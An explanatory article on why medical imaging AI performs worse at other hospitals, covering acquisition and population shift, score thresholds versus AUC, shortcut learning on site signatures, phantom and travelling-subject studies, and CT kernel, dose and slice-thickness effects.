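# How scanner, protocol and preprocessing differences make medical imaging AI fail at other hospitals

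## How medical images are made and how a change in them becomes a wrong answer

Medical imaging AI is software that analyses an image of the inside of the body, or of a tissue sample, and returns information a clinician can use, such as a probability of cancer, the outline of a tumour or the volume of an organ. Most of it today uses neural networks, which are models with millions of adjustable numbers that developers tune on example images with known answers. These models tend to do well on new images from the hospitals that supplied the examples, and less well on images from other hospitals. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (2026) summarises a systematic review by Yu and colleagues in which most radiology algorithms scored lower on outside data than on their developers' own data.

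When a model performs worse at another hospital, part of the drop comes from the patients, who may be older or sicker, and part from the images. Two scanners can produce different images of the same patient, and the network's only input is the pixel values. Whether a difference in pixels changes the diagnosis depends on where in the imaging process it arises and how the model's output is used to make a decision.

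### From patient to model input

Every medical image starts as a physical signal. An X-ray detector records how much radiation passes through the body, and computed tomography (CT) does the same from many angles around the patient. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) picks up radio signals from hydrogen nuclei in a strong magnetic field. Ultrasound times echoes, and in pathology a slide scanner photographs a thin slice of stained tissue. The protocol, meaning the machine settings a site uses for a given examination, determines much of how the signal is produced and recorded, such as the radiation dose in CT or the timing of the radio pulses in MRI.

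In CT and MRI, a reconstruction program computes the image from the raw signal, and its settings affect how the image looks. The best-known setting in CT is the reconstruction kernel, a filter that controls sharpness and noise. A sharp kernel makes fine edges clearer but also makes noise more visible. Plain radiographs do not need this kind of reconstruction, but the manufacturer's software still adjusts their contrast and sharpens their edges before anyone looks at them. Manufacturers do not disclose most of these reconstruction and processing methods.

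The machine then stores the image in DICOM, the common standard format for medical images. Each file has a header with text fields that record the machine, the settings and the processing. In principle a developer can use the header to trace a difference between two images to its cause, but the fields are incomplete in practice. *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (2026) points out that PadChest, a large Spanish collection of chest radiographs, gives only the manufacturer, although the processing algorithm can vary between devices from one maker. Storage can also change the image. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found that one department at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York archived its radiographs with inverted colours, so that air appeared white. They noticed this only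 when they looked through the images by hand after training their models.

The last stage is preprocessing, which turns a stored file into the array of numbers a network accepts. For mammograms, Kilim and colleagues (2022), in *Physical imaging parameter variation drives domain shift*, discarded overexposed images, blanked everything except the largest bright region to remove printed markings, evened out the local contrast, and flipped images so that all the breasts faced the same way. Many pipelines also shrink the image greatly (Zech and colleagues went down to 224 by 224 pixels) and apply z-score normalization, which subtracts the image's mean intensity and divides by its standard deviation. This normalization cancels a uniform change in brightness or contrast, but it doesn't correct the changes that kernels and manufacturers' processing tend to make, such as changes in sharpness or noise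 texture, or changes that affect dark and bright regions differently.

### Changed machines and changed patients

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) is the source of the usual vocabulary for these differences. Z is the patient's real anatomy, which nobody observes directly, and X is the image, which is an imperfect measurement of that anatomy. Two probability distributions therefore matter: P(Z), the distribution of anatomy among the hospital's patients, and P(X | Z), the distribution of images the hospital produces from a given anatomy.

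Acquisition shift is a change in P(X | Z), meaning that the same body produces a different image because the machine, settings, stain or processing differs. Population shift is a change in the patients themselves, such as their age or the severity of their disease. Castro and colleagues use a separate term, prevalence shift, for a change in disease rate, but that is also a change in who the patients are, so it belongs with population shift.

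The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Suppose a model gives higher scores at a new hospital. If the scanner caused the rise, the scores need correcting. If the new hospital has more disease, the scores should be higher, and lowering them to the old level will hide real cases. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that methods that work against acquisition shift fail when prevalence has changed.

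The effects of scanner differences and patient differences are hard to separate because both often change when a model moves to another hospital. Castro and colleagues imagine a tumour-outlining model that developers train on research scans from a 3-tesla MRI machine, mostly of older patients, and then deploy on ordinary 1.5-tesla clinical scanners, where the images are lower quality and the patients are younger. Large public datasets have the same problem. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that MIMIC-CXR comes entirely from one Boston hospital and over-represents critically ill patients, while CheXpert comes entirely from Stanford. Scanners and patients can also differ together within one hospital. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm, and Zech and colleagues found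 pneumonia in 41.1% of portable radiographs from the wards, compared with 32.8% from the emergency department.

Researchers can sometimes separate the effect of the machine from that of the hospital by choosing their data well. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* (2024) describes a network trained three times to tell COVID-19 from control chest radiographs, using different mixtures of images from two institutions and three manufacturers. The models worked across institutions as long as the X-ray devices had the same type of response function, roughly the curve that relates incoming radiation to pixel value, but not across devices with different types. At least in this study, which covered one disease and two hospitals, the equipment mattered more than the hospital.

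### Scores, thresholds and AUC

A typical diagnostic model gives each image a score, and the software flags the case if the score is above a set value, called the decision threshold. Sensitivity is the share of diseased people the software flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it does not flag. Screening programmes also track the recall rate, the share of all screened people they call back for further tests. Since nearly everyone screened is healthy, the recall rate depends almost entirely on specificity.

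The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the scores and requires no threshold. Adding the same amount to every score therefore leaves the AUC unchanged, but it can greatly change sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold. A developer who checks only the AUC at a new hospital will miss failures in which the scores shift but keep their order.

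### When all the scores move

A made-up screening programme shows the size of the effect. In it, 7 people in 1,000 have cancer, and the threshold is 1.5. Scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the mean is 0 for healthy people and 2 for people with cancer. The difference between a random cancer score and a random healthy score has mean 2 and standard deviation √2, so the cancer score is higher 92% of the time, which makes the AUC 0.92.

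On the original machine, the threshold is 1.5 standard deviations above the healthy mean, and 6.7% of healthy people exceed it. It is half a standard deviation below the cancer mean, which gives a sensitivity of 69%. If the hospital buys a new machine whose slightly different images add half a standard deviation to every score, the threshold is then only one standard deviation above the healthy mean, and 15.9% of healthy people exceed it.

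| | Original machine | Every score up by 0.5 | Every score down by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 84% | 50% |
| Specificity | 93% | 84% | 98% |
| Recall rate | 7.1% | 16.3% | 2.6% |
| Cancers flagged per 10,000 screened (of 70) | 48 | 59 | 35 |
| Healthy people recalled per 10,000 screened | 663 | 1,575 | 226 |

The programme could have had the same jump in sensitivity on the old machine by lowering the threshold. It presumably chose not to, because finding ten or eleven more cancers would have meant about 900 more false alarms. A shift in the other direction is worse, because the software misses half the cancers, and harder to notice, because recalls fall and nobody complains about the workload.

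*Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern in real mammography models, whose AUC holds up on a new scanner while their sensitivity and specificity drift. Because the ranking is intact, a new threshold or a realignment of the scores can restore the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity without retraining the network, provided the disease rate has stayed about the same.

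### When the ranking is lost

When the features a network relies on look different in the new images or are missing from them, its scores for diseased and healthy patients start to overlap. This lowers the AUC, and no choice of threshold can undo the overlap.

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) made the broadest measurement of these performance drops across scan types in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*. They split seven public datasets (four of CT, two of MRI, one of chest X-rays) by scanner manufacturer, with tasks ranging from finding kidney tumours to detecting an enlarged heart. For each manufacturer group, they trained a network on two thirds of the patients, set aside a sixth for testing, and tested the network on its own group and on the other one. They repeated everything ten times with different random seeds. They applied z-score normalization to all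 images, so any differences that remained were ones this step did not remove.

AUC fell in ten of the 13 comparisons that Guo and colleagues tabulate. The mean change was -0.097 for MRI, -0.067 for X-ray and -0.02 for CT. They suggest that AUC falls more for modalities whose acquisition settings vary more in practice. MRI has several settings, such as echo time and flip angle, that directly change the contrast between tissues, whereas CT acquisition is much more standardized. They did not test this hypothesis.

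The averages are based on little data. One comparison dominates the MRI average. In it, a prostate network trained on Siemens scans dropped from 0.791 to 0.505 on scans from other makers, no better than chance. Without that comparison, the mean change for MRI is -0.034, a smaller drop than for X-ray. The X-ray figure averages only two numbers, -0.018 and -0.116, both from one Brazilian hospital. Results also varied widely between runs. A breast MRI network trained on GE scans fell from 0.836 to 0.764 on Siemens scans, but the standard deviations over the ten runs were 0.085 and 0.138, both larger than the drop.

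Splitting the data by manufacturer also puts different patients in each group, and in the prostate data the patients from non-Siemens scanners seem to have been harder to classify. Even a network trained on non-Siemens scans scored only 0.692 on them. The Siemens network scored 0.187 lower than that, so roughly a third of its original drop of 0.286 may have nothing to do with a mismatch between scanners. The paper's appendix describes the asymmetry the other way round, with Siemens-trained networks performing well on other makers' scans, so the direction deserves little trust. The study makes a good case that changing manufacturer usually reduces performance, but its evidence for the ranking of MRI, X-ray and CT is much weaker.

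The same experiments also tested two simple fixes. Adding some of the other manufacturer's images to the training set noticeably improved results for prostate MRI but helped little for CT, where there was little room for improvement. Adding random noise to the training images never helped.

### When a measurement crosses a cutoff

Some software outputs a measurement instead of a disease score, and a clinical guideline supplies the threshold. Suppose a guideline calls for a follow-up scan once a lung nodule reaches 6 mm, and a new CT setting makes the software measure every nodule 0.5 mm larger. Nodules that used to measure between 5.5 and 6 mm now trigger a scan, while the recommendation for all other nodules stays the same. The harm depends on how many patients have nodules close to the threshold, which the average measurement error does not show. A bias that looks negligible in a technical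 report can therefore still reclassify a good number of patients if nodules near that size are common.

### When the machine stands in for the disease

In the failures above, the model still responds to the disease, but less accurately. A model can also respond to something other than the disease. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) defines shortcut learning as reliance on correlations that are predictive in the training data but have no causal link to the task. For example, if one hospital has far more pneumonia than another, anything that identifies the hospital also predicts pneumonia, and a network trained on data from both can reduce its training error by using it.

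In a classic 2018 study, Zech and colleagues used 158,323 chest radiographs from Mount Sinai, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network to identify an image's source, and it was correct for 99.98% of test images from Mount Sinai and 99.95% of those from the NIH. The metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image revealed the source, but so did most other parts of the image. On average, 36 of 49 subregions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

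Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Because of this difference, ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at the images, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined data. A pneumonia network trained on data from both hospitals reached 0.931 on the combined test set. Its AUC was 0.805 and 0.733 when it was tested on each hospital separately, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, and 0.815 on outside data from Indiana. The network therefore did no worse on the outside data than within each training hospital, but the difference in pneumonia rates had inflated its combined score of 0.931.

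A second experiment showed that uneven pneumonia rates between the training hospitals can make a network worse elsewhere. Zech and colleagues constructed training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When the cases were split evenly, the network scored 0.739 on the two training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When nearly all the cases came from Mount Sinai, the score on the training hospitals rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are imprecise, but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is far too wide to be due to chance.

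Preprocessing has not removed these signatures. In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) trained networks to tell apart four of the most popular chest radiograph collections after standardising the images' file format, compression and size, cropping them to the lungs and covering the top corners, where markers usually sit. Their best network scored 99.28 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both missed images and false attributions; guessing would score about 25. The score was still 98.96 with only the heart and lungs visible, and 93.67 with the images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Scrambling all the pixels, which destroys texture and keeps only the mix of brightness values, lowered it to 62.52. Dack and Dai conclude that intensity and texture drive most of the effect. Some of it probably comes from the patients or how they were positioned, though, because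 organ outlines with no intensities still gave a score of 88.62.

The origin of an image also affects foundation models, a newer kind of network that developers train once on a very large collection and then reuse for many tasks. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 public foundation models by how much each pair agreed on which images were most alike. On chest radiographs, that agreement depended more on the source dataset and the radiographic view than on the medical findings.

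None of this proves that a diagnostic model relies on the cues available to it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) states that to show a model relies on a shortcut, researchers must manipulate the cue, break its link with the disease, or compare the same tissue under different acquisition conditions. The 2018 experiments with artificial training sets did this for whole hospitals, but they did not separate the effects of different machines from those of different patients.

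*Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (Bender, Knopp and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the machine's effect. Photoacoustic imaging sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound the tissue gives off in response. The team examined four units of the same commercial model and found that each had its own pattern of noise, laser energy and faulty sensors. Even after a five-step correction, a network could perfectly tell two of the units apart from images of patients. The team then trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs, while varying how strongly disease was correlated with device in the training data. When the two were uncorrelated in training, performance was stable whatever their correlation in the test data. When the training correlation was moderate, the network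 did well on test data with the same correlation and got steadily worse as that correlation weakened or reversed. When the training correlation was complete, the predictions depended on the device alone.

Training data with that kind of imbalance are still in use. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) uses a public collection of brain tumour MRI in which almost all the images without a tumour come from a single source. A network could score well on this collection by learning what that source's images look like.

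## Measuring a scanner's effect with phantoms and travelling subjects

Researchers separate the effect of the machines from that of the patients by keeping the subject of the scan the same. They reconstruct one raw scan in several ways, send a phantom (a manufactured object with known properties) from site to site, or scan the same person on many machines.

### One scan, several reconstructions

A CT scanner can store the raw signal from a scan and compute several images from it. Any difference between those images comes from the reconstruction, because the patient, position and radiation dose were the same. The patient needs no extra scan, so hospitals can collect such images from ordinary patients with real disease, and studies of how reconstruction kernels affect AI rely on them. Comparing these images doesn't measure the effect of the rest of the machine, because the X-ray tube and detector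 stay the same. A manufacturer's reconstruction software also generally runs only on raw data from its own scanners.

### Phantoms

Hospitals mostly use phantoms to check that a scanner works properly. *CHIMGEN*, which describes a Chinese brain imaging cohort, lists the checks made with the American College of Radiology's MRI phantom: geometric distortion, slice thickness, resolution, evenness of brightness and ghost images. A scanner can pass all these checks and still give unstable measurements of a particular part of the body. Buchert, Suppa and colleagues (2025), in *Easy-to-use and easy-to-interpret quality control*, warn of this for the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease.

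Some phantoms have known true values, so a site can compare its readings with those values as well as with other sites' readings. The Radiological Society of North America's Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers Alliance helped develop one for diffusion MRI, which contains vials of polymer solution in ice water. Diffusion depends on temperature, and the melting ice keeps the vials at 0 °C, where their diffusion values are known.

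*A Multi-Centric Anthropomorphic 3D CT Phantom-Based Benchmark Dataset for Harmonization* (Amirian, Bach and colleagues, 2025) used a much more lifelike phantom, made by printing a real patient's CT scan onto sheets of paper with iodine ink. Its liver section contains two cysts, a metastasis, a benign blood-vessel growth and two areas of normal tissue. The team scanned it on 13 scanners from four manufacturers at eight Swiss institutions, using one protocol based on a survey of local practice. They used five radiation doses and repeated nearly every setting ten times, producing 649 scans. They reconstructed each scan in two or three ways, which gave 1,378 image series.

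At a fixed dose, series from the same scanner had a root-mean-square difference of 7 to 11 Hounsfield units (on this CT scale, air is −1,000 and water is 0). Series from different scanners differed by 24 to 85 units. Identical Siemens models at different hospitals still differed by 31 units in one pair and 39 in the other, although imperfect alignment of the phantom may explain some of that. Radiomic features, which are numbers computed from an image region by formula, clustered clearly by manufacturer.

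These differences hardly affected a simple AI task when the training data covered many scanners. Classifiers trained on 12 scanners to tell the four tissue types apart were at least 98.5% accurate on the thirteenth. With only one training scanner, accuracy fell to between 82% and 95%, depending on the type of feature. Amirian and colleagues acknowledge that the task was easy. The test patches came from the same spots in the same phantom as the training patches, so a classifier only had to recognise a familiar piece of printed paper imaged by a different scanner, which is easier than classifying a new patient's tumour. The phantom also can't imitate the lungs, because nothing in it can be less dense than paper.

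### Travelling subjects

A travelling subject is a person whom researchers scan on several machines within a short time so that they can attribute differences to the machines. The images show real anatomy, and software can process them like any patient's. In the better studies, researchers also scan each person repeatedly on one machine, because results vary even when the scanner has not changed. *Inter- and Intra-Scanner Variability of Automated Brain Volumetry on Three Magnetic Resonance Imaging Systems in Alzheimer's Disease and Controls* attributes this variation to head movement, positioning, noise, short-term changes in the body and the time of day, among other causes.

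The Frequently Traveling Human Phantom is one healthy man, 48 years old at the start, who had 557 brain scans on 116 MRI scanners at 96 sites between July 2017 and February 2020. Most of the sites were private practices and small hospitals. They used the sequences their scanners' manufacturers recommended, so the data reflect everyday practice better than most research scans do. On most visits, he had several scans in a row without getting up.

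ON-Harmony, a project of the universities of Oxford and Nottingham, has fewer scanners but more people and more types of image. *A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation* (Warrington, Torchi and colleagues, 2025) describes the full dataset. Twenty healthy volunteers each visited six 3-tesla scanners from a pool of eight, made by GE, Philips and Siemens. Nine of them each had five more sessions on one of those scanners, bringing the total to 165 sessions. Each session produced five types of image: T1-weighted structural, T2-weighted structural, susceptibility-weighted (which is sensitive to iron), diffusion and functional MRI. The team matched the protocols as closely as the machines allowed, so the differences between ordinary hospitals are probably larger.

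Travelling-subject studies are expensive, and most include only a few healthy people, so they rarely show how a scanner affects the appearance of disease. One exception is *Quantifying brain volumes for Multiple Sclerosis patients follow-up in clinical practice*, which scanned 19 patients at 1.5 and 3 tesla on the same day. Another is *Harmonizing MR Images Across 100+ Scanners* (Hays, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), which tested HACA3+, an image translation method, on travelling subjects who included nine people with multiple sclerosis. In long studies, the participants and scanners also change. *A longitudinal multi-scanner multimodal human neuroimaging dataset* followed four travellers for four years, during which one participant dropped out and had to be replaced, and all three sites upgraded their scanners.

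### Splitting the variation

The usual analysis treats each measurement as an average value plus three independent deviations, one for the person, one for the scanner and one for the individual scan. Their variances add up:

total variance = σ²(person) + σ²(scanner) + σ²(repeat)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of this total that comes from real differences between people:

ICC = σ²(person) / [σ²(person) + σ²(scanner) + σ²(repeat)]

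An ICC of 1 means that none of the variation comes from scanners or repeat scans, and an ICC near 0 means that almost all of it does.

For following one patient over time, the smallest detectable change is more useful. It is the smallest difference between two scans that measurement error alone would produce less than 5% of the time:

smallest detectable change = 1.96 × √2 × σ(error) ≈ 2.77 × σ(error)

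The √2 is there because both scans have errors. σ(error) is σ(repeat) if the patient stays on one scanner, and √[σ²(scanner) + σ²(repeat)] if the patient moves between scanners.

*Automatic segmentation of the thalamus using a massively trained 3D convolutional neural network* (Opfer, Krüger and colleagues, 2022) measured thalamus volume in 477 scans of the travelling man with three programs, and in 4,872 patients with no known neurological disease. The thalamus is a relay station deep in the brain that shrinks early in multiple sclerosis. With FastSurfer, a public program, the standard deviation of the measured volume was 0.09 mL between repeat scans and 0.62 mL between scanners. Among the patients, it was 1.09 mL after adjustment for age and head size.

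Those patients came from 160 scanners, so the 1.09 mL already includes scanner differences. Subtracting the variances gives 1.09² − 0.62² − 0.09² = 0.80, so the real standard deviation between people is about 0.89 mL. The ICC is 0.80 / 1.19 = 0.67, which means about a third of the variation among these patients does not come from differences between their brains. The same arithmetic for all three programs gives the last three columns of this table.

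| Program | Repeat scans, SD (mL) | Between scanners, SD (mL) | All patients, SD (mL) | ICC | Smallest detectable change, same scanner (mL) | Smallest detectable change, different scanners (mL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New network by Opfer and colleagues | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| FastSurfer | 0.09 | 0.62 | 1.09 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 1.74 |
| FSL | 0.15 | 0.63 | 1.15 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 1.80 |

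With FastSurfer, a patient who changes scanners would have to lose 1.74 mL before anyone could be confident of the loss, seven times the loss needed on a single scanner. These figures are approximate because they assume that scanners affect everyone as they affected one man, and because the scanner column also includes any effect of repositioning him and any change in his brain over the years.

Opfer and colleagues suggest that the new network's measurements vary less between scanners because its training images came from 170 scanners. It detected a significantly small thalamus in 24% of 127 people with multiple sclerosis, compared with 16% for FastSurfer and 11% for FSL. Their test widened each patient's margin of error to account for the program's variation between scanners, so a program with less variation was likely to flag more people. They had no independent check that the extra cases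 were real.

Stability alone is also a poor guide to quality. Buchert and colleagues point out that a program that always reported a hippocampal volume of 3.0 mL would be perfectly stable but useless. They measured the travelling man's hippocampus with 19 programs, whose average variation ranged from 0.3% to 5.5% between back-to-back scans and from about 1% to almost 7% between sessions on different scanners or sequences.

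### When a high ICC hides an offset

Some versions of the ICC leave the scanner term out of the denominator, so they measure consistency rather than absolute agreement. Amirian and colleagues use one of these. If a scanner adds 2 mL to every result, a consistency ICC doesn't change, much as adding a constant to every score doesn't change the AUC.

Even an ICC that includes the scanner term can be high when people differ a lot from one another. *Lifespan Volume Trajectories From Non–harmonized T1–Weighted MRI Do Not Differ After Site Correction Based on Traveling Human Phantoms* reports ICCs between 0.873 and 0.992 for 23 young adults scanned at three sites, but one site measured total brain volume about 2% lower than the others and white matter about 5% lower. Offsets of that size matter little when comparing very different people, but they do matter when applying a fixed cutoff or following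 a patient who moves between sites.

### Scanner differences against differences between people

*A resource for development and comparison of multimodal brain 3 T MRI harmonisation approaches* (Warrington, Ntata and colleagues, 2023) analysed data from the first ten ON-Harmony volunteers and sorted hundreds of brain measurements into 23 groups. In six groups, the typical variation between scanners was more than three times the variation between repeat scans. In five, it was larger than the variation between people. Data from the full set of 20 volunteers confirmed that variation between scanners overlaps with variation between people, although diffusion results became more consistent after newer GE scanners replaced two older machines.

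The volunteers' ranking also changed between scanners. If each scanner only added its own constant, the ranking would be the same on all of them, apart from repeat-scan noise. Warrington and colleagues found that few groups of measurements came close to keeping the same ranking, and that agreement was worse between manufacturers than among the three Siemens machines. This suggests that scanners affect different people differently, which the three-part model above leaves out.

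It also limits what harmonization (any method that tries to remove scanner or site differences) can do. ComBat is a statistical method that removes each scanner's offset and scale from measured features. It reduced the variation between scanners in all the groups the ON-Harmony team tested, but that variation remained greater than the variation between repeat scans. The order of the volunteers barely changed, as one would expect, since shifting and stretching all of a scanner's values leaves their order almost intact.

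Choosing different measurement software did improve the order, and it also changed the size of the scanner effect. On the same images, the volumes of cortical regions varied by 5.6% between scanners with one method and by 3.3% with another. *Inter-scanner reproducibility of brain volumetry* found an even larger contrast. White matter volume differed between a GE and a Philips scanner by 8.4% with FreeSurfer and by 1.0% with AccuBrain. A figure for the scanner effect therefore applies only to a particular combination of scanners and software.

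### Why diffusion and functional MRI vary more

Structural MRI gave the most consistent measurements in ON-Harmony. A volume depends mainly on where the software draws the boundary between tissues, and image brightness can change quite a lot without moving that boundary much.

Diffusion MRI depends more directly on the hardware. The scanner applies strong magnetic gradients, and software uses the resulting loss of signal to estimate how freely water moves. Gradient strength differs between models, and the oldest GE machine in ON-Harmony could record useful data only at the weaker of the two diffusion settings. Diffusion and functional MRI also use a very fast readout that distorts parts of the image, and the correction is imperfect. Some diffusion measures are small numbers, so the same absolute error is a larger percentage of them.

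Manufacturers implement the same sequence differently, which adds to the differences between scanners. *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Yang, Shomal-Zadeh and Gholipour, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers ran one openly specified diffusion sequence on scanners from two manufacturers. This reduced the between-scanner error in fractional anisotropy, a measure of how directional water diffusion is, by 35–50% across various brain regions compared with the manufacturers' own sequences.

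Resting-state functional MRI measures how closely activity in different brain regions rises and falls together while a person lies still, and that activity changes from one scan to the next. In ON-Harmony, these measurements varied more between repeat scans on one machine than between people. Changing the scanner made comparatively little difference, so removing scanner effects would leave most of the variation in place. By contrast, measurements from susceptibility-weighted images were about as repeatable as other measurements on one machine but varied more between scanners than between people, which makes them a much better target for harmonization.

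### Scanner error and yearly brain loss

People with multiple sclerosis lose roughly 0.5–1% of their brain volume a year, according to *Scan-rescan reliability assessment of brain volumetric analysis across scanners and software solutions*. In that study, repeat scans on the same scanner varied by less than 0.09% with the two best of seven programs, so the smallest detectable change is about 0.25%, less than a year's loss. *BrainLossNet* found errors of similar size by comparing pairs of scans of the travelling man from single sessions, during which he could not have lost brain tissue. The 95th percentile of the apparent loss was 0.20% with a new network and 0.32% with SIENA, an established program.

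The error is much larger when the scanner changes. In *Relationships between Head Circumference, Brain Volume and Cognition in Children with Prenatal Alcohol Exposure*, eight adults were scanned at four sites, and each person's measured brain volume varied by 1.5% across the scanners. People differed from each other by 7.7%, so the ICC was 0.994, and the study concluded that the scanner had little effect. That conclusion is reasonable for pooling people from several sites. For a single patient, however, the smallest detectable change would be about 4.2%, which is at least four years of brain volume loss in multiple sclerosis.

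Measurements of smaller structures tend to be less reproducible. *Reproducibility of Structural and Diffusion Tensor Imaging in the TACERN Multi-Center Study* reports that the volumes of individual brain regions varied by 3.3% on average across seven scanners, compared with 1.1% on repeat scans.

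## CT: reconstruction kernel, slice thickness and dose

CT should be the easiest kind of scan to compare between hospitals, because its pixel values have a physical meaning. The scanner measures how strongly each small volume of the body (a voxel) weakens X-rays, and the image gives the result in Hounsfield units (HU):

HU = 1000 × (μ − μ(water)) / μ(water)

Here μ is the attenuation coefficient, which measures how quickly a material absorbs or scatters the beam. Water is therefore 0 and air about −1,000 on every scanner, and calibration keeps the average over a large, uniform region fairly consistent. Most problems for AI come from differences in how widely the values scatter around that average and how sharply they change at edges, both of which depend on settings that each site chooses. *Harmonizing the National Lung Screening Trial* (Krishnan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counted 41,019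 combinations of settings in that trial, which screened American smokers and former smokers for lung cancer at 33 institutions.

### How a kernel trades noise against resolution

Filtered back projection is the classic way to compute a CT image. It spreads the X-ray shadow from each angle back across the image along the lines the X-rays took. Adding up all the angles puts each structure in the right place but surrounds it with a blurred halo. To cancel the blur, the method filters each shadow before spreading it, amplifying fine detail more than coarse. The filter also amplifies random noise, because noise is fine detail too.

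The reconstruction kernel determines how much of the finest detail remains in the image. A sharp kernel keeps or boosts both fine detail and noise. A soft kernel suppresses them, which gives a smoother image with blurred edges. Each suits different tasks, so hospitals often compute two series from one chest scan. Gianko, Oliveira Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the influence of kernel selection on chest computed tomography image quality*, describe this as routine at their hospital in Gothenburg. AI software may therefore receive either series, depending on how the hospital sets up its network.

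### Emphysema scores

Emphysema destroys lung tissue and leaves air in its place. The usual CT score is the percentage of lung voxels below −950 HU, and noise inflates it. Suppose every voxel in a healthy lung has a true value of −870 HU. If the noise has a standard deviation of 30 HU, only 0.4% of the voxels fall below −950 HU. If the standard deviation is 90 HU, 19% do, although the average is still −870 HU.

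Krishnan and colleagues measured the effect in pairs of images computed from the same raw scans. The differences below are root-mean-square values from the trial's first screening round.

| Manufacturer | Soft kernel | Sharp kernel | Difference between lung voxels (HU) | Difference in emphysema score (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | B30f | B50f | 43 | 11.4 |
| Siemens | B30f | B80f | 94 | 28.1 |
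| GE | STANDARD | BONE | 56 | 9.4 |
| GE | STANDARD | LUNG | 75 | 19.5 |
| Philips | C | D | 38 | 15.8 |
| Philips | B | D | 39 | 14.1 |

The sharp kernel gave the higher score in all six pairs. The differences between kernels are large errors, since in one common grading system a score below 5% is normal and 25–50% is moderate disease. Converting the sharp-kernel images to the soft-kernel style with a neural network reduced the differences to 1–3 points.

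The kernel also affected TotalSegmentator, a widely used network that outlines organs and tissues. Its measurements of fat under the skin differed by about 800 cm³ between GE's STANDARD and LUNG images of the same people. The trial's images all came from filtered back projection, according to Krishnan, Li and colleagues (2025) in *Multipath cycleGAN for harmonization of paired and unpaired low‐dose lung computed tomography*. Later reconstruction methods suppress noise better, so newer scanners may show smaller gaps.

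### Radiation dose

At a lower dose, fewer X-rays reach the detector, so the image is noisier. Noise variance is inversely proportional to dose, so cutting the dose to a quarter doubles the standard deviation of the noise.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Radiation Dose to Measurement Accuracy Relationship across Multiple Metrics*, tested how radiation dose affects automatic measurements. They took 50 chest scans with matched 10%-dose versions, subtracted one from the other to isolate the noise, and added scaled copies of that noise back to imitate other doses. They then compared each patient's classification at each simulated dose with the one from the full-dose scan.

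At a quarter of the full dose, roughly the level used in lung cancer screening, only 58% of the emphysema classifications matched, mostly because of false alarms. Correcting for the average HU offset at that dose raised the figure to 92%. The team calculated the offset from the same 50 patients, so the correction might work less well on new patients.

Measurements that average over a large organ were much more robust. Even at 3% of the full dose, about the dose of a chest X-ray, fatty liver was classified correctly in 88% of patients without any correction, and an enlarged heart in 94%. The assessment of bone density in a lumbar vertebra was 98% accurate at a quarter of the dose but deteriorated quickly below that, because the network could no longer outline the vertebra, and correcting the HU values hardly helped. A separate network for scoring calcium in the coronary arteries was 96% accurate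 at a quarter of the dose but produced no output below 5% of the full dose.

### Slice thickness

A voxel's value is an average over its whole depth, so thick slices mix neighbouring tissues, which is called the partial volume effect. If solid tissue at 50 HU fills half of a voxel and lung at −850 HU fills the rest, the voxel's value is −400 HU, which matches neither tissue.

Thick slices tend to hide emphysema, whereas sharp kernels exaggerate it. In *The Impact of CT Reconstruction Parameters on Emphysema Index Quantification, HU‐Based Measurements*, Mohamed, Abd El Bassset and El-Shahawy (2026) marked a region of emphysema in each of 31 patients and reconstructed the scans at 12 thicknesses. The median value rose from −996 HU at 0.6 mm to −959 HU at 10 mm. At 10 mm, at least a quarter of the patients had regions that averaged above −950 HU, the usual upper limit for emphysema.

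The effect of slice thickness on nodule detection depends on the nodule's size. Soliman (2026), in *Reconstruction Interval Z-Phase Dependence of AI Detection Sensitivity*, ran an open-source nodule detector on 154 scans with simulated changes in thickness. Sensitivity was 84.8% at 1 mm, 82.4% at 3 mm and 71.6% at 5 mm. The detector found 92.4% of nodules when the distance between slices was less than half the nodule's diameter, but 61.4% when the distance was at least as large as the diameter. Some of that gap must be due to nodule size alone, since small nodules are harder to find at any thickness.

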